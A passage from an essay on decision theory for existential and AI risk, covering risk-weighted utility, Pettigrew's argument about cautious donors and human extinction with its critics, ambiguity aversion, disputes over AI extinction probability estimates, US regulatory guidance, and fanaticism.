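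It also does not help to divide the problem into many small decisions, as with the thousand projects that together cut the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 9 per cent. Someone with a k of 1.5 should judge the projects together, and would value the whole reduction at about 1.4 per cent of the value of survival, compared with 1 per cent for someone neutral about risk.

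## Checking which outcome is the worst: extinction or a miserable future

A cautious person values reducing the risk of extinction more than a risk-neutral person does, but only if extinction is the worst thing that could happen. If humanity could survive in a condition worse than extinction, such as permanent enslavement to a small ruling class, a cautious person gives extra weight to that future instead. Measures that help humanity survive may then make the worst outcome slightly more likely.

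Suppose that in the three-option example, a tenth of the futures in which the technology works are miserable, with a value of −100. Delay still cuts the chance of extinction from 10 to 4 per cent, but it raises the chance of a miserable future from 9 to 9.6 per cent. With R(p) = p^k, a government prefers delay to deploying now only if k is above about 1.47, compared with 1.29 when nothing was worse than extinction.

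The effect on maximin is more drastic. It would rank an option that was certain to end humanity, with a worst case of 0, above any option that left a chance of misery. Maxipok treats all existential catastrophes alike, so it gives no reason to object to a policy that replaces a chance of extinction with an equal chance of permanent misery.

### Pettigrew's four futures

Pettigrew uses this possibility to challenge longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are ensuring that humanity has a long future and improving that future. Longtermists usually argue that such work has the highest expected value. Pettigrew keeps their view of which outcomes are good and changes only the rule for choosing under risk. Pettigrew does not advocate extinction. Many readers, Pettigrew expects, will conclude that something is wrong with the ethical assumptions, but Pettigrew remains agnostic about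 what to conclude.

In the model, a donor can do nothing or give to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund works to prevent extinction, and the Quiet End Foundation works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity. One unit of utility is a year of life with extraordinarily high pleasure. Ten billion people living like that for a billion years would produce 10¹⁹ units, and the same number living in constant pain for as long would produce −10¹⁹.

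| Future | Utility | Probability if the donor does nothing | Weight at k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 3.2 in 100 million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1.5 in 10 million |

A donation to the Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and a donation to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount. The other three futures gain or lose probability in proportion to what they already had. A donation to the Happy Future Fund therefore raises the probability of each by about one part in 100,000 of its current value.

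A donor who maximises expected utility would easily choose the Happy Future Fund. Giving to it adds about 1.01 billion units through the happy future and loses about 10 million through the miserable one, for a net gain of about a billion units. By comparison, saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of life.

At k = 1.5, the happy future's weight is (10⁻⁵)^1.5, or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁸. The miserable future's weight is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1.5, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The same donation now gains 4.8 million units through the happy future and 1.5 million through the mediocre one, but loses 15.2 million through the miserable one. This makes it about 9 million units worse than doing nothing, while giving to the Quiet End Foundation gains about as much.

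The donor turns against survival mainly because a moderately cautious person gives almost no weight to a one in 100,000 chance of something wonderful. Extra attention to the worst case accounts for only a small part of this reversal. The happy future's weight is about a three-hundredth of its probability, while the miserable future's weight is one and a half times its probability.

### How the switch depends on the probabilities

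Let p be the probability of the happy future and q the probability of the miserable one. If the mediocre future is left out, and q is small, preventing extinction and hastening it come out equal when

p^k = q

With p at 10⁻⁵ and q at 10⁻⁷, the switch comes at k = 7/5, or 1.4. Including the mediocre future raises it to about 1.41. A donor less cautious than this should prevent extinction, and a more cautious one should hasten it.

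| Chance of the happy future | Chance of the miserable future | k above which hastening extinction ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1.94 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion | about 230 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.0 |

Making the miserable future ten times less likely moves the switch to 1.94, which is still within the range of ordinary caution. Making it a hundred times less likely effectively removes the problem, because the gain through the mediocre future alone then outweighs the loss through the miserable one, but nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of a hundred.

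In the last row, the happy future is still a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but both are 10,000 times as likely as before. Someone with a k of 1.5 or 2 would then favour preventing extinction. A longtermist can therefore be moderately cautious and still avoid the conclusion if they think a long and happy future is a realistic prospect rather than a one in 100,000 chance.

Pettigrew tests the model in other ways and finds it more robust. For a k of 1.5 or more, hastening extinction still ranks highest whatever the initial chance of extinction, and across a wide range of effects that a donation might have on that chance. In these tests, the happy future remains very improbable, so they don't address the weakness in the last row.

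### Whether survival can be worse than extinction

The model measures value only by human pleasure and pain, and assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good. Pettigrew considers several people who might reject this, including some who would also count animals and artificial minds. Counting them adds to both the possible happiness and the possible suffering. So far, human lives have improved enormously over the past few centuries, but the average welfare of farm animals has fallen sharply as their numbers have grown.

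Others think that art, science and philosophy have value beyond the pleasure they give. A happy future would contain a great deal of them, and their absence would not make a miserable future worse. If these goods made the happy future three times as valuable, a donor with a k of 1.5 would go back to preventing extinction. For a donor with a k of 1.6, these goods would have to make the happy future about nine times as valuable.

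A more direct objection is that the existence of humanity, or of any intelligent beings, is good in itself. If this made even a miserable future better than none, extinction would again be the worst outcome, and caution would favour preventing it. Pettigrew replies that people value humanity for what it can do, such as creating things and caring for one another, and that it would do none of this in a permanently miserable future. A similar reply applies to the idea that we owe it to past generations to carry on, since they presumably wanted humanity to have a good future, not just any future.

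Winston Churchill took a similar view of the worst futures. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh 2024) quotes his remark that a collision with a star "might be a merciful deliverance" from one such future. People who agree with him can still think that future is far too unlikely to affect what we should do now.

### Choosing for people whose attitude to risk is unknown

So far, the argument applies only to donors who are cautious themselves. Pettigrew extends it to everyone by adapting Buchak's Risk Principle, which is about decisions that affect other people. Under that principle, someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise assume the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable.

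In Buchak's example, an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave moderate pain from a spasm or mild pain from a pulled muscle. If you don't know how your acquaintance feels about risk, Buchak thinks you should use ice, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

Nobody knows how people in the distant future will feel about risk, so Buchak concludes that decisions that mainly affect them should be very cautious. She suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of possible results as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. If R(p) = p^k, that weighting corresponds to k ≈ 2.6. Someone with this weighting would hasten extinction under the original probabilities in Pettigrew's model, but would prevent it if the happy future had a one in 10 chance and the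 miserable one had a one in 1,000 chance.

Pettigrew thinks Buchak's principle goes too far. If there is only a one in a million chance that your acquaintance would refuse a gamble, you don't have to refuse it on their behalf. A government may also build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people are cautious enough to oppose them. In Pettigrew's amended version, the chooser combines the attitudes to risk the affected people have or might have, and gives extra weight to the more cautious ones. This version applies only when someone could be harmed, so you may book a holiday for a cautious friend that will be either good or wonderful, even if they would have preferred one that was sure to be very good.

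The case for the extra weight comes from an example about eight roped climbers. The leader must decide whether to go on to the summit or turn back, and has no time to consult the others. If the leader falls on the next stretch, everyone will fall and be badly hurt. All eight agree on how good the summit would be and how bad the injuries would be, but five would take the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks the leader should still turn back.

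Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too. Pettigrew therefore argues that the combined attitude to risk of everyone affected may be cautious enough to favour the Quiet End Foundation, and that even a risk-neutral donor would then have to decide by that attitude.

This step depends heavily on how the chooser combines the attitudes, and a small risk-neutral minority can reverse the conclusion. Pettigrew suggests, as an illustration, a weighted average of people's risk functions. Suppose 97 per cent of the weight goes to people at Buchak's limit and 3 per cent to risk-neutral people. The average gives the happy future a weight of about 3 in 10 million, nearly all of it from the risk-neutral people. The miserable future gets about 2.5 in 10 million, so the group should prevent extinction.

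### Whether others' caution should count

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh question why anyone should defer to other people's attitudes to risk. On Buchak's account, such an attitude is a person's judgement about how to pursue their goals, and need not reflect what is good for them. Someone who wants to help them may therefore have little reason to adopt it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh allow exceptions for legal representatives and elected officials, so their objection applies less to governments than to private donors.

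Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also explain the climbing example differently. They say the leader should turn back because it is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing the patient's attitude to risk. Under the amended principle, the surgeon would apparently have to worry that the patient might be very cautious. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh do not insist that there is a duty to avoid imposing such risks without consent, only that it fits people's reactions better. But future generations can't consent, so an appeal to consent does not settle what we should do for them.

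### People who may never exist

The main objection in Mogensen (2024), *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, is that respect for people's attitudes to risk can't be workably extended to choices that determine who will exist. The argument starts with a case where the population is fixed. In the example from Mogensen's 2022 working paper of the same title, two people each have a welfare of 5, and a coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Both have the risk function R(p) = p², so each values the gamble at 0.5² × 11 = 2.75 and would rather keep the 5.

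Total welfare would rise from 10 to 11 however the coin landed. Someone who applied the pair's shared risk function to total welfare, as Pettigrew's method requires, would therefore flip the coin against both people's wishes. Mogensen argues that this is a strange way to respect their attitudes. Respecting them would mean working out how good each option is for each person, by that person's own attitude to risk, before combining the results.

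Pettigrew replied that we must justify our choice of a risk function to other people, but not every decision we make with it. Mogensen answers that this duty must come from respect for persons, not only from a concern for good outcomes. Pettigrew aims his argument at longtermists who care only about good outcomes, so they have no reason to accept the duty.

Combining individual results works when the same people will exist whatever happens. But someone who might never be born has no level of welfare in outcomes where they don't exist, so we can't calculate how good the gamble is for them. Some philosophers give non-existence a welfare of zero, which Mogensen finds as incredible as giving logic a temperature. Counting only the people who are certain to exist avoids the problem, but then the principle hardly applies to the distant future.

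Another repair is to calculate each person's prospects assuming a particular population exists, and then apply risk weighting again across the possible populations. Mogensen shows that, under this method, adding a happy person can make a gamble worse. In an example with three equally likely states, a gamble scores about 6.7. Adding one person with a life worth living to one of the states, and changing nothing else, lowers the score to about 4.6. With the extra person, two of the states contain the same population, so the method penalises uncertainty within that population as well as uncertainty about which population will exist.

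Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a related puzzle about a future parent. A child born while the parent is in their twenties would be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. A different child, born in the parent's thirties, would certainly have a satisfied life but would grow up to love risk. Either choice turns out to be wrong, because the resulting child's attitude to risk favours the other one. The cautious child's attitude favours having waited for the safe life, and the risk-loving child's favours having taken the gamble.

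These objections challenge the claim that everyone must be cautious on behalf of future people. They do not affect the earlier argument about a donor who is cautious anyway and cares only about total welfare.

### Reducing the misery directly

One reply to that donor is that humanity should at least wait, because later generations will know more about whether the future is likely to be miserable and may be able to prevent misery elsewhere in the universe. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that risk weighting can undermine this reply. In their example, there is a 30 per cent chance that the civilisations on two planets both become dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70 per cent chance that both become utopias, worth 100 each. Extinction is worth 0. With R(p) = p², the gamble on a single planet has a risk-weighted value of −2, so humanity would rather end its own civilisation. If it waits, there is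 a 50 per cent chance that it will also be able to reach the other planet and stop the gamble there.

Ending at once scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5. Waiting adds a middling outcome, in which both planets are empty, and this outcome takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. A person who wants to avoid an unacceptable gamble should therefore give up a chance to stop the same gamble elsewhere. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is enough reason to reject risk weighting.

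A better reply is to work on the causes of misery, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that if we reduce the chance of a miserable future by a given amount, it is better to make a happy or mediocre future more likely than to make extinction more likely. This is true whatever the donor's attitude to risk. Work on these causes could also help people alive today.

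The numbers in Pettigrew's model strengthen this reply. A donation to the Quiet End Foundation raises the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 and lowers the chance of the miserable future by only about one in a trillion. A political reform that removed a thousandth of the chance of the miserable future would lower that chance a hundred times as much as the donation does, without making extinction any more likely.

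Pettigrew considers a version of the model in which both charities also improve humanity's prospects if it survives. If they double the chance of the happy future, then at k = 1.5 even a slight reduction in the chance of the miserable future puts the Happy Future Fund ahead. At k = 1.7, the miserable future would have to become about five times less likely. A very cautious donor could still prefer extinction if misery proved hard to prevent.

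But real attempts to end humanity would not resemble the Quiet End Foundation's work. Most people want children or will have them anyway, and the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement concedes that it will not persuade everyone. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that the remaining methods would involve violence or environmental ruin and could leave survivors in a poorer, more hostile world. Trying to hasten extinction could therefore raise the chance of the miserable future that a cautious donor most wants to avoid.

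## Deciding when the probabilities are unknown

In Pettigrew's model, a donor with a k of 1.5 should hasten extinction if the chance of a miserable future is one in 10 million, but should prevent extinction if the chance is one in a billion. No evidence could show the donor which figure is closer to the truth. Such uncertainty is called ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, after the American economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921.

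John Maynard Keynes published a book on probability in the same year and gave his best-known examples of uncertainty in 1937. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, and even the weather is only moderately so. But he wrote "We simply do not know" about the chance of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years' time. People have to act anyway, and Keynes thought they relied on habits that could fail at any moment, such as assuming that the future will resemble the past or copying everyone else. Sunstein gives a modern example of the first habit, in which someone might reason that AI will not cause horrific harm because new technologies have not done so thus far.

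Ignorance about probabilities comes in degrees. A danger known to have a probability between 1.99 and 2 per cent is almost an ordinary risk, while one whose probability could be anywhere from 1 to 99 per cent is close to what Sunstein calls pure uncertainty. At the extreme, people cannot even list the possible outcomes.

### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg showed that unknown probabilities affect how people choose, even in simple bets. In one example, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. You win $100 if someone draws a ball of the colour you bet on.

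| Bet | Winning balls |
|---|---|
| Red | 30 |
| Black | 0 to 60 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 |
| Black or yellow | 60 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probability for black fits both choices. Someone following probabilities would make the first choice only if they thought black less likely than red, and the second only if they thought it more likely, since yellow wins either way.

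The curvature of utility cannot explain the pattern, because every bet pays the same $100. Buchak's risk weighting cannot explain it either if the bettor has a single probability for each colour, because a bettor who follows that rule still prefers the more likely of two ways to win the same prize. People seem to dislike not knowing the odds, apart from any dislike of bad odds.

### Whether a probability can be missing

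Phillips-Robins denies that policymakers ever lack probabilities, relying on the economist Milton Friedman's argument that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. New Yorkers may say that nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but they still take the train to work. They would stay at home if they thought an attack at all likely, so their behaviour reveals a low estimate.

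A related argument is that people can protect themselves against a guaranteed loss only by keeping their betting odds consistent with the laws of probability. Someone who pays $60 for a ticket worth $100 if a technology proves safe, and $60 for another worth $100 if it does not, loses $20 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Critics object that a sensible person can simply refuse strange bets. Phillips-Robins answers that policymakers cannot refuse, because doing nothing about climate change is also a choice, and society will be worse off if they choose badly.

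That answer establishes less than it seems to. Unlike a Dutch book, which guarantees a loss, a bad policy leads to a loss only if the facts are unfavourable. A person can also avoid Dutch books without having exact probabilities, for example by paying at most $40 for either ticket. If a seller offers the tickets separately at $45 each, this person may turn down both and miss a sure profit of $10, but they would accept the two as a pair.

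We can also infer less from choices than Friedman's argument requires. In the three-option example, if a government that follows expected value delays the technology rather than forgoing it, we learn only that the government puts the chance of an unfixable danger below about 57 per cent. And no probability is consistent with the choices people commonly make about Ellsberg's urn.

Sunstein accepts that behaviour can imply probabilities but denies that this makes them worth following. An observer could work out probabilities from the decisions his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but the dogs still face real uncertainty. He quotes Jon Elster's example of a political scientist asked whether Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. The scientist could produce a number, but nobody would act on it. When Sunstein asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years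 is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, he means that nobody has grounds for choosing between these figures.

Phillips-Robins replies that policymakers should respond to poor estimates by making better ones. Rules of thumb such as the precautionary principle suffer from the same human biases, while estimating probabilities at least lets policymakers work systematically and correct their numbers as they learn.

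The two positions are closer in practice than in theory. Sunstein thinks pure uncertainty is rare, since regulators can often say that the probability of a danger is between 1 and 5 per cent. Phillips-Robins thinks that estimates for extreme risks only suggest a direction, and wants agencies to support them with a qualitative argument. The remaining dispute is whether someone who knows only a range should reduce it to one number.

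One old way to do so is the principle of insufficient reason, which gives every possibility the same probability. Sunstein calls it arbitrary, and the three-option example shows why. If each of the three states has a probability of one third, delay has an expected value of 61.3, compared with 40 for forgoing the technology. But if advisers divide the unfixable danger into three ways it could kill everyone, each of the resulting five states gets a probability of one fifth. The expected value of delay then drops to 36.8, and forgoing becomes the best option even though nobody has learned anything new.

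### The dispute over AI risk estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, say that governments should not base decisions on anyone's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could not reject, and they say nobody can justify these estimates. They do not object in principle to putting probabilities on unique events.

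A forecaster could justify an estimate by pointing to similar events, as insurers do for drivers and scientists do for asteroids. People have suggested comparing AI with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these comparisons are no help in judging whether people could lose control of a superintelligent system. There is no theory to base an estimate on either, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement.

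Those judgements vary widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent, and three-quarters of them gave 1 per cent or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past accuracy cannot show whom to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives an answer below 1 per cent. On one common scoring method, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the better forecaster was 95 per cent likely to have the better score. The number is this large mainly because the two forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, their scores would differ only on those with a true probability below 1 per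 cent, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough, or about 1,000 if all the events were that rare. A habit of exaggerating small risks is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. But a good record on rare floods or bankruptcies might still be weak evidence of someone's judgement of AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low because, they argue, the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions.

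Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare and distant events are useful in general and can be useful for policy. A reader of the original essay made a more damaging point. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is a judgement about the risk they say nobody can estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do good even if the danger is negligible, and the reader asks why governments should not also require that policies do good if the danger is high.

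The burden of proof may be a sound principle for deciding when a state can limit people's freedom, but it provides no evidence about whether restriction or continued development is safer. Another reader objects that policymakers need to know how much a measure would change the risk, and they cannot learn that from a single probability of doom. It is hard even to define what the risk from AI would be without any safety work, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them.

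Widely differing estimates can still lead to the same decision. Suppose, for illustration, that the total danger of deploying the technology in the three-option example were one of the tournament's figures for AI, with two-fifths of it unfixable as before. Deploying would have a higher expected value than delay at every figure up to 12 per cent, because delay becomes better only above about 12.7 per cent, so the disagreement would make no difference. But if extinction were worth −100 instead of 0, delay would become better above about 6.5 per cent, and the choice would depend on which experts the government believed.

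### Resilience as a policy for unknown odds

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, recommend a broad set of defences, of which making AI systems behave as intended is only one. They think the most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and say that it "must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want safety to depend on controlling who has them. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but oppose preserving existing arrangements for their own sake.

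Resilience measures, such as spare hospital capacity and secure backup systems, suit a government that does not know how likely each disaster is, because they can help in many kinds of disaster. But they can reduce the risk of extinction only when a catastrophe unfolds slowly enough, or leaves enough survivors, for people to stop it from killing everyone.

Kapoor and Narayanan had already favoured resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, summarises their policy argument as a warning that drastic measures against superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. The critic thinks AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. If so, the warning covers only one of the relevant possibilities. A full comparison would also include what happens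 if governments rely on resilience and AI turns out not to be normal.

### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis needs less information than the other methods for choosing with incomplete probabilities. The analyst calculates how likely a danger would have to be for two options to have the same expected value, and then judges only whether the real chance is higher or lower. For example, if a security rule costs $100 million and would prevent an attack that does $10 billion of damage, it breaks even when the chance of the attack is 1 per cent.

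Sometimes a range of possible values is enough to make a decision without any probabilities. Sunstein imagines a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits worth anywhere from $150 million to $5 billion. The rule is worth adopting because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. The method fails when the range is so wide that either choice could be right, as with a technology whose benefits and harms could each be anything from nothing to $900 billion.

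In the three-option example, delay is worth 92 unless the danger is unfixable, and forgoing the technology is always worth 40. Forgoing therefore has the higher expected value only if

92 × (1 − p(unfixable)) < 40

which means that the chance of an unfixable danger is above about 57 per cent. The example puts it at 4 per cent, so that figure could be 14 times too low and delay would still be better.

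The choice between deploying and delaying is much more sensitive to the exact probabilities. If the chance of the unfixable danger stays at 4 per cent, delaying becomes better once the chance of the fixable danger exceeds about 7.7 per cent. In the example, that chance is 6 per cent, and nobody could reliably tell 6 per cent from 8 for a technology that has never been deployed. A government could therefore be confident that it should not forgo the technology and still have no good reason to prefer either deploying or delaying.

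### Choosing by the least favourable probabilities

When break-even analysis cannot settle a choice, a government can work with a set of probabilities. Manski recommends that researchers report the range their evidence supports, and criticises "incredible certitude", which is giving exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions. Suppose inspectors have tested 80 of 100 devices and found 4 dangerous ones. Without assuming anything about the other 20, they can say only that between 4 and 24 per cent of the devices are dangerous. If they assume that the untested devices resemble the tested ones, they can report exactly 5 per cent, but that figure is no more reliable than the assumption.

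Friedman advised scientists to choose one hypothesis when several fit the evidence equally well, even if the choice was partly arbitrary. Manski objects that Friedman never explained why they should choose only one, when they could report what each hypothesis predicts.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for a rule that uses such a range. The chooser calculates each option's expected value under every probability distribution in a set P, and picks the option whose lowest result is highest:

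max over options c of [ min over p in P of EU(c) under p ]

The rule is the same as ordinary expected value when the set contains only one distribution, and the same as maximin when it contains every possible distribution. It also fits the common choices about Ellsberg's urn. People tend to prefer a bet on red, which is worth $33, to a bet on black, which could be worth nothing. They also tend to prefer "black or yellow", which is worth $67, to "red or yellow", which could be worth as little as $33.

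Suppose that in the three-option example the chance of the fixable danger is between 2 and 15 per cent, and the government knows only an upper limit on the chance of the unfixable danger.

| Upper limit on unfixable danger | Lowest expected value of deploying | Lowest expected value of delay | Value of forgoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 81 | 88.3 | 40 |
| 20% | 65 | 73.6 | 40 |
| 60% | 25 | 36.8 | 40 |

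The cautious choice is to delay if the upper limit is 20 per cent, but to forgo the technology if it is 60 per cent, even if almost all the evidence points to a much lower danger. A single expert who insists on a high figure can therefore change the decision if the government includes that figure in its set.

Phillips-Robins's objection to thresholds for realistic threats applies here too, because deciding which probabilities to include requires judging how plausible they are. But that judgement can be rough. Any limit below about 57 per cent keeps delay ahead of forgoing, so the government only has to decide whether a higher figure is credible.

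Uncertainty about the unfixable danger gives the government no reason to delay instead of deploying, because testing does not reduce that danger. If the fixable danger were known to be exactly 6 per cent and the limit on the unfixable danger were 20 per cent, deploying would be slightly better than delaying, by 74 to 73.6.

Like risk weighting, the rule can lead people to make plans they later want to abandon. Someone who follows it prefers a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Suppose they then learn that the ball is not yellow and are allowed to switch bets. Red now has at least a one in three chance and black may have none, so they want to switch to red. Both bets win if the ball is yellow, so the original choice affects the outcome only when the ball is not yellow, which is when they would want to change it.

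### Mixing the lowest and highest values

A less pessimistic rule, alpha-maximin, also takes account of the most favourable probabilities. In the version Buchak uses, an option's score is

α × (highest expected value) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected value)

where α is between 0 and 1. Someone with an α below 0.5 is averse to ambiguity, and an α of 0 gives Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

Suppose the unfixable danger could be anywhere from 1 to 60 per cent and the fixable danger from 2 to 15 per cent. The expected value of deploying then ranges from 25 to 97, and that of delaying from 36.8 to 91.1. With an α of 0.25, deploying scores 43, delaying 50.4 and forgoing 40. Forgoing ranks first only if α is below about 0.06, and deploying only if it is above about 0.67. Even a government that strongly dislikes unknown odds would therefore delay, although under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule it would forgo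 the technology.

The evidence does not determine α, and the score is unaffected by anything between the two extremes. Two sets of estimates with the same end points get the same score, even if nearly every estimate is close to 1 per cent in one set and close to 60 per cent in the other.

Buchak treats caution about unknown probabilities and caution about known ones as independent attitudes, so a person can have both. Such a person applies risk weighting under each probability distribution, then mixes the results. With R(p) = p^1.5 and an α of 0, this person ranks forgoing the technology above delay once the upper limit on the unfixable danger passes about 43 per cent. For someone cautious only about unknown probabilities, the threshold is 57 per cent.

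### Robust satisficing

Analysts who advise on long-term problems such as water supply often recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that performs acceptably across the widest range of plausible conditions. This method requires more choices than the earlier ones, because the analyst has to decide what level of performance is acceptable and how to measure the width of a range, as well as which conditions are plausible.

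Suppose the unfixable danger is between 1 and 20 per cent, the fixable danger is between 2 and 15 per cent, and the government considers an expected value of 70 good enough. Delaying reaches 70 throughout these ranges. Deploying falls short if the two dangers together exceed 30 per cent, and forgoing never reaches 70, so the government delays. If an expected value of 40 were good enough, all three options would reach it throughout these ranges, and the government could not use this method to choose between them.

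The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad have examined whether this rule is sound or merely convenient. They worry, among other things, that it may rely on hidden probabilities. If the government raises its standard to 85, no option meets it in every combination of the two dangers. Delay meets it in about 35 per cent of combinations and deploying in about 29 per cent. Favouring delay on this basis would give equal weight to equal parts of the range, much as the principle of insufficient reason does.

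They also ask why anyone should settle for an acceptable result instead of looking for the best option while still giving weight to robustness. One defence they discuss draws on voting theory, treating scenarios as voters. A government might adopt the option that is acceptable in the most scenarios, as a committee might choose the candidate whom most members can accept. For extinction, it is difficult to decide what counts as acceptable. A government that counted any survival as good enough would in effect follow maxipok and forgo the technology.

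### What American regulators must do

Federal agencies in the United States follow official guidance on these problems when they analyse major regulations. The guidance, *OMB Circular No. A-4, "Regulatory Analysis"* (Bolten, 2003), was issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees regulation. The circular told agencies to assume in general that society is risk-neutral, and to justify any other assumption. Where a lack of data causes the uncertainty, it suggested that they consider deferring the decision until after further study, but warned that delay has costs too. Sunstein points out that agencies often cannot calculate those costs because of the missing information.

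In 2022 Phillips-Robins proposed an amendment on catastrophic and existential risks. Under it, agencies would have estimated costs and benefits numerically even for extreme dangers, accounted for fat tails, and also made the case in words whenever the result depended on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. He had noticed that some agencies ignored risks below an arbitrary threshold, and that no public regulatory assessment had tried to calculate the value of reducing the risk of pandemics or controlling hostile AI.

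In November 2023, a new circular (OMB 2023) replaced the 2003 version and lowered the standard discount rate to 2 per cent a year. The old one had asked agencies to use both 3 and 7 per cent. The lower rate gives distant catastrophes more weight. A loss of $1 billion a century from now counts as about $138 million today at 2 per cent, $52 million at 3 and just over $1 million at 7.

*U.S. Final Circular A-4* (2023) set the new version to take effect for proposed rules in March 2024 and for most final rules in January 2025. But on 31 January 2025 an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), directed OMB to revoke it and bring back the 2003 text, which now applies. In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) likewise restored the 1992 version of the companion guidance on federal programmes.

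Neither version of Circular A-4 applies to most of the government's decisions about catastrophe, because the circular covers only formal rulemaking. Phillips-Robins notes that agencies don't use that process to decide which research on dangerous pathogens to fund or how to keep nuclear weapons safe.

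## Handling tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

Maximising expected value can give results that trouble many people when the stakes are enormous and the chance of affecting them is tiny, even if nobody disputes the probabilities. Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one in ten billion chance of saving 10¹⁵ people in the distant future. The gamble has an expected value of 10¹⁵ / 10¹⁰ = 100,000 lives, so a donor who maximises expected value takes it. The almost certain result is that 1,000 people die and nobody is saved.

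Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that, for any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough that a chance of winning it at that probability is better than the sure good. A matching view about losses holds that people should accept any sure loss to avoid a tiny chance of a large enough disaster. Some of the most extreme examples involve existential risk. Russell (2021) points out in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that Bostrom's most conservative estimate in 2003 implied that cutting existential risk by one in 10²⁴ would be better than saving 100,000 people directly.

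The three-option example avoids the problem only because its values stop at 100. Suppose there were a fourth option that would almost certainly kill everyone but had a one in ten billion chance of a future worth 10¹⁵. Its expected value would be 100,000, compared with 90 for deploying now. Risk weighting doesn't solve the problem. At k = 1.5 the gamble scores (10⁻¹⁰)^1.5 × 10¹⁵ = 1, so a government would turn it down. But if the future were worth 10¹⁷, the gamble would score 100 and beat delay, which scores 86.5.

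### The St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging

In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The first toss adds ½ × 2 = 1 to the expected value, the second adds ¼ × 4 = 1, and every later toss adds another 1, so the total is infinite. A player who maximised expected value would therefore pay any finite price for a single game, even though the chance of winning 1,000 or more is only one in 512.

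In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli suggested that people value money logarithmically, which makes the game worth only 4. But the paradox returns if the prizes grow faster. With prizes of 4, 16, 256 and so on, each the square of the one before, expected logarithmic utility is infinite. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that such a game exists for any utility function without an upper limit.

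Bostrom's 2009 dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* presents a more personal version of the problem. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something worth far more. Pascal is almost sure the mugger is lying. But if Pascal puts the chance of repayment at one in a quadrillion, the mugger can promise more than a quadrillion times the value of the wallet.

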